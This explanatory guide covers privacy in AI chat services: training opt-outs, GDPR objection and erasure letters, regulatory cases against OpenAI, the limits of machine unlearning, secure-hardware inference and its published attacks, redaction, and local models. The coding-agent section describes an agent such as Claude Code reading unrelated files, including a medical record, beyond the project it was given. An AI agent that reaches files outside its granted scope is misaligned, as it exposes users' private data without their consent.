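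There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a chat provider training on conversations that a user had refused to share. The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without valid consent, but they objected to how it obtained consent and did not report any ignored refusals. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because an outsider would have great difficulty finding one.

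### What a user can check

A user can check the position of the switch and take a dated screenshot of it. Other signs are less reliable. One ChatGPT user found a value called "isOptedOut" set to false in a browser cookie, a small file that a website stores on the user's computer, and worried that OpenAI had ignored the setting. In *Bug fix*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, Mark G. replied that the value seems to control whether the cookie stores account information, and that he had seen nothing in the code connecting it to training. A "false" value therefore doesn't show whether training is on or off.

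A ChatGPT data export can show users which chats OpenAI still has under their name, including any they thought they had deleted. But the Canadian regulators found that the exports were hard to read and did not always include everything OpenAI held about a person. In response, OpenAI promised a more readable format by early November 2026, and clearer information for users who want to challenge an export. Even a complete export would not show which chats OpenAI had copied into a training set.

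Nobody outside the company can inspect that set. The regulators reported that OpenAI gives people access to personal information in its training data only when it can verify that the information relates to them alone, and otherwise tells them only whether their name appears. Ms Keller would learn very little from a "yes". Public web pages supplied more than 99% of the pretraining text for the models the regulators examined, so the name could belong to another Maria Keller on a school website.

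Once OpenAI has removed the account details, neither the company nor the user can easily trace a particular chat.

### A routine for keeping it off

1. Turn off every switch that applies. For ChatGPT, send the portal request as well.
2. Take a screenshot of each setting with the date visible, and keep any confirmation of the portal request.
3. Check again once a month, and whenever you change, cancel or restart a plan or install a major update.
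4. Don't rate replies. In Claude Code, don't use `/feedback` on a session that contains anything private.
5. If a switch has come back on, turn it off, take another screenshot, and delete any sensitive chats since the last check.

The date matters because opting out again covers only new conversations. Suppose Ms Keller has ten chats a day and checks the switch on the first of each month. If it resets on a random day, OpenAI can train on an average of about 150 chats before she notices. With weekly checks, the average would be about 35. She should promptly delete the chats she has had since her last screenshot, before OpenAI separates them from her account.

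Checking monthly is probably enough for someone who mostly asks for recipes and letters. Anyone who discusses unpublished research on a personal account should check weekly.

### What an outside audit would have to test

A consumer group or a newspaper could test whether the switch stays off without any help from OpenAI. It could open several hundred accounts in different countries and turn training off in all of them. It would then update the app on some, let paid plans lapse on others, leave the rest alone, and look at the settings a month later. If an update resets the switch on a share q of accounts, the chance that a test with n updated accounts catches at least one reset is

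1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If updates reset the training setting on 1 account in 100, a test of 100 accounts would have a 63% chance of finding at least one reset, and a test of 300 accounts would have a 95% chance. A few dozen people comparing notes on a forum could easily miss the problem, or see it by chance and think it is common.

Checking whether OpenAI trains on chats from users who have switched training off is much harder. The method proposed in *Behavioral Canaries* would not work here because it relies on ratings, and rating a response on ChatGPT lets OpenAI train on the conversation even with training off. An auditor would need access to OpenAI's systems at the point where the company selects chats for training, before it removes the account details. The auditor could then compare the selected chats with each account's settings at the time, and with a log showing whether the user, an app update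 or a plan change last changed the training setting.

A sample would give only a rough answer. If an auditor took 10,000 random conversations from users who had refused training and found none among the chats selected for it, the true rate of mistakes would probably be below 3 in 10,000. If those users had 100 million conversations in a month, as many as 30,000 could still have gone into training. Software could check every conversation, because the company already has both lists on its computers.

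The Canadian investigation did not go this far and relied largely on OpenAI's written statements, interviews with its employees and its internal evaluations. OpenAI now has to send the regulators quarterly reports with supporting evidence until it has met its commitments. These include clearer notices, better exports and controls on old datasets, but not a test of whether OpenAI leaves chats out of training when users refuse.

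## Using legal rights to object and delete

A provider can change the terms of its training switch, but it can't withdraw the rights people have under data protection law, which also gives them a regulator to complain to. These rights are broadest in the European Union and the UK. California's are narrower and cover only its residents, so Ms Keller, who lives in Ohio, can't use them.

### Consent and legitimate interest

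The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for everything it does with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The UK kept almost the same rules after leaving the EU. Two of these grounds, consent and legitimate interest, matter for training on chats.

Consent has to be free, specific and informed, and the person has to give it through a clear action. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about cookies, that a pre-ticked box doesn't count. A provider that sets its training switch to "on" by default would therefore struggle to claim that users consented.

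A company that relies on legitimate interest doesn't need the user's agreement, but it has to pass a three-step test. For Mr Okafor's transcripts, the company would have to show that building a better coding agent is a lawful interest, that it needs transcripts like his to do it, and that his interests don't outweigh its own. The last step depends on how sensitive the material is, what he could reasonably expect when he signed up, and what the company does to limit harm.

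Under the GDPR, people who consented to the use of their data can withdraw consent at any time. If the company relies on legitimate interest instead, people can object under Article 21 for reasons connected with their own situation, and the company must stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. They can object to direct marketing, including profiling for adverts, without giving a reason, and the company can't refuse. They can also get a copy of their data under Article 15 and have it erased under Article 17 in certain cases, for example after a successful objection.

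People who never opened an account have these rights too. If Ms Keller and her landlord lived in Germany, he could object to OpenAI training on the lease, but he would first have to find out that she had uploaded it.

### The regulators' opinion on AI models

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published an opinion on AI models in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal ground for developing a model if the company passes the three-step test. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* lists some of the safeguards that would count in a company's favour, including an unconditional opt-out offered from the start. ChatGPT's switch comes fairly close to that. Google's Keep Activity setting fits less well, because users who refuse training also lose their saved history.

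The EDPB (2024) also considered whether a trained model itself contains personal data. It concluded that models trained on personal data can't always count as anonymous, and that regulators have to judge each case. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting someone's data from it or getting that data through ordinary questions. A model that completed a stranger's letter with Ms Keller's real address would not qualify as anonymous.

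If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model still holds personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the company may keep using it. A second company that takes over such a model should check where the data came from. If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use, according to slides by the EDPB (2025). The company could therefore keep a model that had memorised nothing about anyone, though regulators could still fine the company. If the breach is serious enough, the opinion allows them to order the company to erase the training data or even the model.

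### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. Its Article 88c would have stated in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that member states explicitly opposed the article. Their opposition had softened a month later, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (2026). In September, industry groups still complained in their *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the draft mentioned legitimate interest only in a recital, the explanatory text before a law's articles. They argued that this left companies without certainty and that countries might interpret it differently.

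On 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to restore the article as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies would not need consent, but the balancing of interests and the right to object would remain. Health and other sensitive data could appear in training material only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

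The privacy group noyb reads the same article more harshly. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans". He argues that AI companies' profits would typically override people's rights, even for old chats and for people who were never customers. The group adds that the promised safeguards already apply under existing law, so the Council has added none. That is a fair criticism, but noyb's claim that training would become lawful automatically goes further than the text Cornelißen describes, because legitimate interest includes the balancing test. The article would mostly settle the first step, whether AI training is a legitimate interest at all. That would make the companies' case easier, but objectors could still argue that the balance favors them.

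Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("more AI training, less data protection"; Rudl, 2026). Germany's objections were largely about issues other than AI training, such as cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and its political groups are far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Parliament and the Council must then negotiate a final text, and the current GDPR applies until they agree on one.

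### The Italian fine

Europe has tested these rules against ChatGPT only once. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT data breach, Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. It lifted the ban in April on conditions. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice and introduced a way to opt out of training, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The training switch that ChatGPT users have today is therefore partly a result of the Garante's action.

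In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had begun processing personal data for training without first identifying a legal ground, and had not informed users adequately. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full sum, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

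In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court ruled only on the first of OpenAI's ten arguments, which concerned who had the power to decide the case, and did not consider whether the training was lawful. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's EU base leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations from before that date. The court disagreed, because the Garante's case was still open in February 2024 and should have moved to Dublin. Other national regulators had already sent their files there.

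In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the original allegations. As of March 2026, no European regulator besides Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. But the Forum credits regulators with results short of a fine. Meta put its plans to train on Europeans' public posts on hold for nearly a year, and X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train Grok.

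Most large American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, as noyb points out. Ireland's regulator therefore takes the lead on most complaints, and now matters more to users than the regulator in their own country.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose Mr Okafor lives in Rotterdam, uses OpenAI's Codex on a personal ChatGPT plan, and had training switched on until November 2026. He then notices that the agent had been opening a file with his customers' names and addresses. This gives him a good reason to object, but it is also awkward, because he is responsible under the GDPR for his customers' data and should not have exposed it to training on a personal account.

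He turns off every switch first. He does not delete anything yet, because he wants to see what OpenAI holds. Then he writes to the privacy contact named in OpenAI's European policy:

> My ChatGPT Plus account uses this email address. I object under Article 21 of the GDPR to the use of my conversations and Codex sessions for training. Sessions between 3 March and 20 November 2026 contain names and addresses of my shop's customers. Please restrict the use of this data under Article 18 while you consider my objection. Under Article 15, please send me a copy of the personal data you hold about me, and tell me whether you have trained on my sessions, on what legal ground, and who has received them. Once you have sent the copy, please erase the sessions from that period under Article 17, including any copies set aside for training. If you can't find those copies without my account details, please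 tell me what I could send to help. If you refuse any of this, please give your reasons.

If OpenAI receives the letter on 8 December 2026, it has until 8 January 2027 to answer. It can take two more months, until 8 March, if the request is complicated, but it must tell him about the delay and the reasons for it by 8 January. It may also ask him to prove his identity if it has reasonable doubts.

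No published reply to a letter like this one exists to copy from, but OpenAI's statements to Canadian regulators and its own help pages suggest what to expect:

| Request | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Stop training on my data | Yes, from now on |
| Copy of my data | An export, possibly incomplete |
| Legal ground and recipients | General text from the privacy policy |
| Erase the sessions in my account | Yes, normally within 30 days |
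| Erase copies set aside for training | OpenAI can't link them to the account |
| Remove the data from models already trained | Not feasible |

The fifth answer has a basis in Article 11 of the GDPR, which frees a company from most of these requests if it can no longer tell whose data it holds, unless the person supplies information that identifies their data. Mr Okafor could offer a distinctive string from his project, such as the name of his database. He should not send the password or the customer list.

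If OpenAI refuses or doesn't reply, he can complain free of charge to the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, though the Irish regulator will probably lead the case. If he hears nothing about his complaint for three months, he can go to court to make the regulator act. He can also sue OpenAI directly, though few people would do that over training data. OpenAI also has a month to answer a user in Britain, who can complain to the UK regulator, which expects people to contact the company first.

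A complaint is unlikely to produce a quick result, given how long the ChatGPT investigations have taken. The letter may still be worth an hour of his time because it creates a dated record of his objection. If the training setting later switched back on, as some users reported in September 2026, OpenAI could not easily argue that he had agreed. The Council's version of the Omnibus would make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, so a specific request like this one is less likely to be refused than a demand for everything.

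### California

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a large company what information it has collected about them and have it delete what it collected from them. The company has 45 days to answer and can extend this by another 45. Residents can also stop it from selling their information or sharing it for targeted advertising across services.

The Act gives users no general right to object when a company trains its own models on its customers' chats. The closest is the right to limit the use of sensitive information, such as health details, precise location and passwords. That right applies only if the company uses the information to infer things about the person, and a provider could well argue that training doesn't do this. The provider's own opt-out switch therefore gives California users a general way to refuse training that the Act does not.

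Since 2025, the Act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. In principle, a deletion request could therefore apply to a trained model, though no court appears to have tested this. Residents can complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general, but they can sue only over certain data breaches.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's blog post *AI (and other) Companies* (February 2024) warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. Two decades earlier, according to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024),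 the FTC had charged Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading course, with changing its privacy policy, without telling customers, so that it could share their data.

Neither of the large recent changes fits that description well. GitHub announced its new Copilot policy a month in advance, and Anthropic asked each user and excluded old chats unless someone resumed them. A provider that trained on the chats of people who had switched training off would be in much more trouble, because it would have broken a direct promise.

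The FTC has punished broken promises of this kind by ordering companies to delete their models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. It first did so in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms derived even partly from illegally collected Facebook data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*, the FTC alleged that Everalbum told users face recognition was off unless they activated it, when it was on by default, and that it kept the photos of people who left despite promising to delete them. The settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy the models it had built with the data, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024). Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

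By 2023 the FTC had ordered companies to destroy models in five cases, CyberScoop reported, including one against a diet app for children and one against Amazon's Ring cameras. These models were small and specialised. To order the destruction of a leading chat model, a regulator would have to believe that the harm justified taking away a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

The current FTC seems less inclined to try. It has set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, and Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will now want evidence of consumer harm before calling an AI practice unfair. In spring 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he didn't rule out any options, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from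 data deletion remedies*. The 2024 warning was only guidance, and private citizens can't sue under the law behind it.

No American court appears to have ruled yet on whether a provider may train on conversations with its own assistant. Two lawsuits from 2025 concern messages and meetings between people. In January, a LinkedIn subscriber sued the company for allegedly letting others train AI on private messages. He dropped the case within days, after LinkedIn showed his lawyers evidence that it had not used the messages that way. In August, another suit accused Otter.ai, a transcription service, of recording people in meetings without their consent and training on what they said.

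### Why deletion stops short of the model

A company can delete a user's chats from its files, but a trained model doesn't store them as separate records that can be deleted. Every training example adjusts the same set of weights, so no particular weight holds one user's data. The only certain way to remove that user's influence is to train the model again without their data.

No provider retrains a model to remove one person's chats. A heavy user's chats might total 10 million tokens in a year, which is at most about a millionth of a leading model's training text. Retraining would cost as much as the original training, and new requests would arrive before it finished. A deletion request therefore mostly affects models that the provider has yet to train. This is still useful, because providers replace their models every few months and eventually retire the old ones.

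Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data with less computation than retraining the whole model. One exact method divides the training data into, say, 100 parts and trains a separate model on each. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, which takes a hundredth of the computation. For large language models this reduces quality too much, because a model trained on a hundredth of the text is much worse, and combining 100 weak models doesn't produce a strong one.

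Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. The developer runs training in reverse on the unwanted passage, so that each step makes its words less probable, while also training on other text to preserve the model's general ability. In ordinary use, the model can then seem to have forgotten the passage. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested such models by rounding their weights to fewer digits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. With the methods designed to protect general ability, models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after. These methods had changed the weights only slightly, so rounding undid many of the changes.

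The experiments described earlier, in which further training revived half-forgotten email addresses, also suggest that unlearned information can be recovered. Outsiders would need access to a model's weights to use either method, so unlearning could still protect people reasonably well in a closed assistant such as ChatGPT. A filter that blocks the information in the model's answers would give similar protection, but neither unlearning nor filtering counts as erasure.

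Unlearning has two further problems for someone in Mr Okafor's position. The provider needs the text it is meant to remove, so it has to find his sessions or have him send them again. He also can't check the result, because membership tests are too unreliable and a model that doesn't produce his customer list today may still contain it. Unlearning is more useful for fixing a known, specific problem, such as an address the model keeps repeating, than for handling deletion requests in general.

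### Whether default training is lawful

Providers can make a reasonable case in Europe for training on chats without asking for consent. Regulators have accepted that legitimate interest can justify developing a model. Companies tell users about the training, and at OpenAI people can refuse it without losing any features. Few people would answer a request for consent, and those who did might differ from everyone else, so a model trained only on their chats would serve others less well. Industry groups add that companies can't plan investments around a legal ground that each country may interpret differently.

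Critics reply that a right to refuse means little if people don't know about it. The 7% opt-out rate in the small survey cited earlier supports this view. So does the Canadian regulators' finding on consent, although Canadian law differs from the GDPR.

Critics have a stronger argument about sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, religion, sex life and similar subjects unless an exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. In a 2023 case against Meta, the EU's highest court held that when a company collects mixed data in bulk and can't separate the sensitive items, the prohibition covers the whole set. The study of donated ChatGPT histories found personal health information in more than a fifth of conversations. A provider can answer that it never looked for this data and filters it out. The Council's exception for "incidental"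 sensitive data would considerably strengthen that defence, but health information that appears this often is hard to call incidental.

The providers' case is therefore decent for ordinary chats by adults who saw a clear notice, weak for conversations about illness, and weakest for people who appear in somebody else's chat. Whatever Ms Keller chose in her settings, her landlord saw no notice, was not asked, and has no setting of his own to change.

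## Keeping sensitive material out of the logs

Ms Keller could have protected her landlord without any law or setting by leaving his name and signature out of the chat. A provider can't train on, leak, sell or hand to a court something it never received. Several measures reduce what the provider receives or can read, and some take much more work than others:

| Measure | Effort | Protects against | Price | Main way it fails |
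|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | One click per chat | Training, a long stored history | No saved chat | The provider still holds a readable copy for days |
| Assistant in secure hardware | Switching assistant | Training, curious staff, leaks and sales of logs | Fewer features | Flaws in the hardware or its checks |
| Redaction | Minutes per document | Any later use of names and numbers | Time, sometimes a worse answer | Missed details, clues in the remaining text |
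| Isolated coding agent | About an hour, once | An agent reading unrelated files | More interruptions | Secrets inside the project folder |
| Model on your own computer | An afternoon, perhaps a new computer | Every risk on the provider's side | Weaker answers | Logs on your own disk |

### Temporary chats

A temporary chat, which Anthropic calls an incognito chat, does not appear in the user's history, but the provider still stores it for a while. The terms below come from OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's privacy pages of October 2026.

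| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy kept | Up to 30 days | 30 days, or longer under some Enterprise settings | 72 hours |
| Used for training | No, unless the user saves the chat | No | No |
| Personal information the assistant can use | Memories and custom instructions, unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" | Profile preferences and styles, but not memory | — |

ChatGPT users have to choose "Unpersonalized" before the first message, because they can't change the setting later. They can save a temporary chat as a regular one, but the account's normal training setting then applies to it, and ChatGPT may copy its files to the user's library. If the chat uses a custom assistant that sends data to another company, that company may keep the data for longer than 30 days. Users can't save or reopen Claude's incognito chats, which removes the risk that comes from saving a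 chat.

Staff can still read some temporary chats. Google uses human reviewers to protect its services even when a chat is temporary. Anthropic can keep flagged chats for up to two years, and its rule lists no exception for incognito chats.

When Gemini users who have turned off Keep Activity send feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any photos they uploaded, and may keep them for up to three years. If a man asks about a rash in the morning and sends feedback about a recipe that evening, Google also collects his question about the rash.

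Temporary chats suit one-off questions that the user doesn't want in the chat history. They also shorten the time in which a leak could expose the text, though a court could order the provider to keep it longer, as one did for deleted chats in the New York Times case.

### Assistants the provider can't easily read

When Meta launched Incognito Chat for its assistant in May 2026, it pointed out that other companies can still see the questions and answers in their incognito modes, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. That is true of the three modes in the table. Meta's mode uses a relay to hide who is asking and secure hardware to hide what they ask.

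*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Apple uses a relay for the same purpose. The phone sends an encrypted request through another company, which sees the phone's IP address but can't decrypt the request. Apple's servers decrypt the request but don't see the address. The method works as long as the two companies don't combine their records. A relay on its own is much weaker, as Pham and colleagues showed by matching coders' sessions.

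Secure hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a processor feature that encrypts a program's memory so that whoever runs the server can't read it. The phone has to make sure that it is talking to such a machine, and that the machine is running the promised software. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, describes the check, which goes roughly like this:

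1. The phone gets a credential that proves it is running the real WhatsApp without identifying the user. It then connects through another company's relay and sends a random number.
2. The secure machine creates a new pair of encryption keys, one public and one private.
3. The machine's AMD processor signs a report. This contains a fingerprint of the software that the machine started with, the versions of its firmware, and values calculated from the public key and the random number. A fingerprint is a long number that changes completely if anyone alters the software.
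4. The phone checks the signature against an AMD key built into WhatsApp. It also checks that the public key and random number match and that the firmware isn't too old.
5. The phone checks that the fingerprint is in a public log kept by Cloudflare, a separate company, and not on a list of withdrawn software.
6. If every check succeeds, the phone encrypts the message so that only the secure machine can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

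Many language models run almost as fast in secure hardware, according to *πCreds* (2026). Security has been more of a problem. Before Meta launched the system, the security firm Trail of Bits examined it and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one in which the machine loaded a settings file after taking the fingerprint. An insider at Meta could have used that file to load spying software without changing the fingerprint the phone received. In another, the report contained no random number from the phone, so someone who had broken into one machine once could have reused its report on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

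The random number left a weakness. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the signed report to the connection. In all seven, an attacker could make the phone verify a genuine machine but send its data to a compromised one. Meta's system was among those affected, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

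The Mior attack, made public in November 2026, affects the AMD protection that Meta relies on. Researchers at ETH Zurich interfered with the processor's startup so that part of the table protecting its memory stayed blank. They could then switch on a debugging feature and read the protected memory, which worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). They also copied a harmless program's fingerprint into a malicious one, so a phone that trusted the resulting report would treat the malicious program as the harmless one. *Mior* (2026), the team's summary, classes Mior as a software-only attack.

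Mior requires control of the server's basic firmware and of the software that runs its virtual machines. An outside hacker rarely controls both. The company that operates the servers does, and secure hardware is supposed to protect users from that company. The team tested one processor in a laboratory, not a working assistant. AMD planned to send server makers the firmware update in December.

Other attacks require physical access to the server. For *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a small, cheap device that sits between the processor and its memory and drops some new data, so the processor keeps using old data. It interfered with protected machines on both Intel and AMD processors, and on Intel's it could also forge the signed report. According to SC Media, Intel and AMD plan no fix for TEE.fail, an earlier attack that used cheap electronics to extract secret keys.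 Chipmakers gave up resistance to physical attacks to keep the hardware fast (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026), so users still have to trust the server's operator to guard the building.

Outsiders also need to be able to check the software. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. According to TechRepublic, the security firm Secorizon looked at 40 sections of the public log in May 2026 and found that 30 had not moved past their first stage and 10 had never been set up. This suggests that step 5 offered less assurance at that time than Meta had promised, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

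Outside researchers have also examined Apple's system. Dittmar and colleagues took apart the software on Apple devices and found that they could use a "one-time" token, which authorises a request, between two and five times. Apple's servers also skipped a signature check that appears in the company's published code. These flaws mostly affect Apple's control over who uses the service, and none exposed the text of a request. Without telling the user, the device decides whether to send a task to Apple's servers, and it has no setting to keep everything local. Summarising an email uses the servers, for example, but proofreading one doesn't.

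Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that secure hardware does not reconcile AI with private messaging. They have a point, because encryption between two phones protects a message from every company in between, whereas secure hardware requires the user to trust a chipmaker and a server operator. But most people would otherwise use an ordinary assistant, whose provider can open the log whenever its rules allow. Even imperfect secure hardware is a large improvement on that, because there should be no readable log for staff to browse or a new owner to buy.

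### Redacting before sending

Redaction means removing or replacing identifying details. Users have to redact before they send anything, because a provider's filter works on a copy the provider already has.

The easiest form of redaction is to send less. Ms Keller's letter depends on one clause of her lease, so she can paste that clause and leave out the other eleven pages, which contain the addresses and signatures. Then she can replace the names in her prompt:

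| | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Before | "I'm Maria Keller, 14 Elm Court, Columbus, Ohio. Dennis Boyd has kept my $1,400 deposit since 30 September." |
| After | "I'm TENANT, living in Ohio. LANDLORD has kept my $1,400 deposit since 30 September." |

She keeps the state, the sum and the date because the letter depends on them, and puts the names back in her word processor afterwards. The answer is as good as before. The assistant's reply also contains only the placeholders, which matters because OpenAI's researchers found that models stored a secret much more readily when it appeared in the reply but not in the prompt.

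Tools that redact automatically save time but miss things. If a tool misses a share *m* of the details and a document contains *n* of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

For a lease with 20 personal details, that gives:

| Share of details the tool misses | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |

The formula assumes that the misses are independent, but a tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time. Before relying on such a tool, users should run it on a few old documents and count what it leaves in. They should also paste the result as plain text, because a black box drawn over a line in a PDF can leave the words underneath.

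Tests by Staab and colleagues and by Wen and Li showed that removing every name doesn't make a text anonymous. Plausible false details were better at preventing identification, but they can make the answer worse. If a 38-year-old asks about a drug and gives her age as 62, she may get the wrong advice. A sensible rule is to remove whatever a human expert wouldn't need and leave the rest accurate.

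### Isolating a coding agent

Claude Code found the medical record in Vincent's example while looking for useful material in his Documents folder. He never typed or attached it, so no redaction tool would have helped. In *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, Vincent argues that agents work so well largely because they use the user's own files to fill the gaps in careless prompts. He warns that someone with training switched on could therefore contribute the whole project, and perhaps everything else on the disk, as training data.

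The simplest precaution is to give each project its own folder and start the agent there. If Vincent had copied ten harmless notes into a new folder, the agent would have had little reason to look in Documents. But this may not keep the agent inside the folder, because an agent that can run commands with the user's access rights can often open files elsewhere.

A container is an isolated environment that holds only the programs and folders its owner puts in it. If he runs the agent in a container with only the project folder attached, the agent can't reach the medical record even if it tries. People often undo this protection by attaching their entire home folder for convenience. A rented server that holds only the project gives the same protection.

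Most agents can ask for permission before they run a command or open a file. It is reasonable to let an agent run the project's tests without asking, but not any command it chooses. An instruction such as "never open the settings file" is weaker than a permission setting because it relies on the model to comply. A quick way to test a restriction is to put a harmless file in the forbidden place and ask the agent to read it.

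None of this protects secrets inside the project folder, such as the database password in Mr Okafor's settings file. He should keep the real password only on the server that runs his shop, and give the agent a practice database with invented customers and a different password. Then he should change the real password, since the project's history may contain old versions of the file. If he uses Claude Code, he can search the transcripts on his own disk for the old password to see which sessions exposed it. Error messages sometimes contain passwords too, so if an agent asks him to run a command and paste the output, he should read the output first.

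Even with all these precautions, Vincent notes, the transcript records how someone makes decisions and solves problems, and nobody can redact that.

### Models on your own computer

Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download. Free programs run them on a home computer without sending any text to a provider. The memory they need depends mainly on their size:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

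Developers usually shrink models for home use by rounding each weight to about 4 bits, which costs some quality.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Suitable computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop with 16 GB |
| GPT-OSS-20B | about 20 billion | 10 GB | Laptop with 32 GB, or a good graphics card |
| GPT-OSS-120B | about 120 billion | 60 GB | Workstation with 96 GB or more |
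| The largest open-weight models | about 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with several specialised processors |

The first three date from 2025, but a newer model of the same size needs about the same memory. The conversation takes a few more gigabytes, and long documents take more.

Speed depends on how fast the computer can read its memory, because a simple model reads every weight from memory for each token. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second can produce at most 25 tokens a second with a 4 GB model. At that speed, Ms Keller's 270-token letter would take about 11 seconds, and the 2 million tokens that Mr Okafor's agent writes in a month would take about 22 hours, plus the time to read 40 million tokens of input.

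Someone whose laptop is already good enough pays only for electricity. If Mr Okafor spent an extra $1,500 on a more powerful computer and kept it for four years, the upgrade would cost him about $31 a month, more than Claude Pro. Vincent considers the low price of subscriptions the main obstacle to private ways of running agents.

The gap in quality is harder to measure because it depends on the task. In late 2026, open-weight models were still behind the best hosted ones, and those that come closest are too big for a home computer. Apple judged small models good enough for some tasks. In 2025, its devices proofread and rewrote text locally but used larger models on its servers for summaries. A small model is also more likely to get a fact wrong and can't look it up unless the program adds web search. Before relying on one, users can give it ten old, harmless requests and compare the answers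 with those from their usual assistant.

Running a model locally moves the risk to the user's computer. The program may save every chat on the disk, where a thief, malware or an automatic cloud backup could copy it. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) argues that on-device processing doesn't guarantee privacy when the AI is part of the operating system. One reason, as the Apple case shows, is that a device may send some tasks to a server without telling its owner. Encrypting the disk and disconnecting from the internet while the model runs remove much of this risk.

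### A patient, a lawyer and a freelance programmer

Daniel has just learned that he has epilepsy and wants to know whether he can drive and whether to tell his employer. He should use a temporary chat with personalisation turned off and type the relevant facts himself. The assistant needs his age, country, job, medicines and the date of his last seizure, but not his name, his hospital or the PDF of his test results. If he already uses WhatsApp and has Incognito Chat, that would be better, because Meta shouldn't be able to read the conversation. He doesn't need a saved history, since he can keep notes on his phone and paste them into the next chat. A small local model would be more private, but a wrong answer about driving could hurt him more than having his question stored for 30 days without his name.

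Ruth is a solicitor whose divorce case involves bank statements and a report on the children. Her duty is to her client, so she needs a contract as well as technical protection. She should start with a business account whose chats aren't used for training and, if her firm can get it, zero data retention. Incognito chats in Claude Team and Enterprise accounts aren't hidden from her firm, because the account owners can export them. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta built Incognito Chat on WhatsApp so that it can't read the chats, whereas other companies only promise not to. But Meta's announcement did not set out a training policy for these chats or the record-keeping controls a firm needs, so Ruth would have nothing in writing to show her client.

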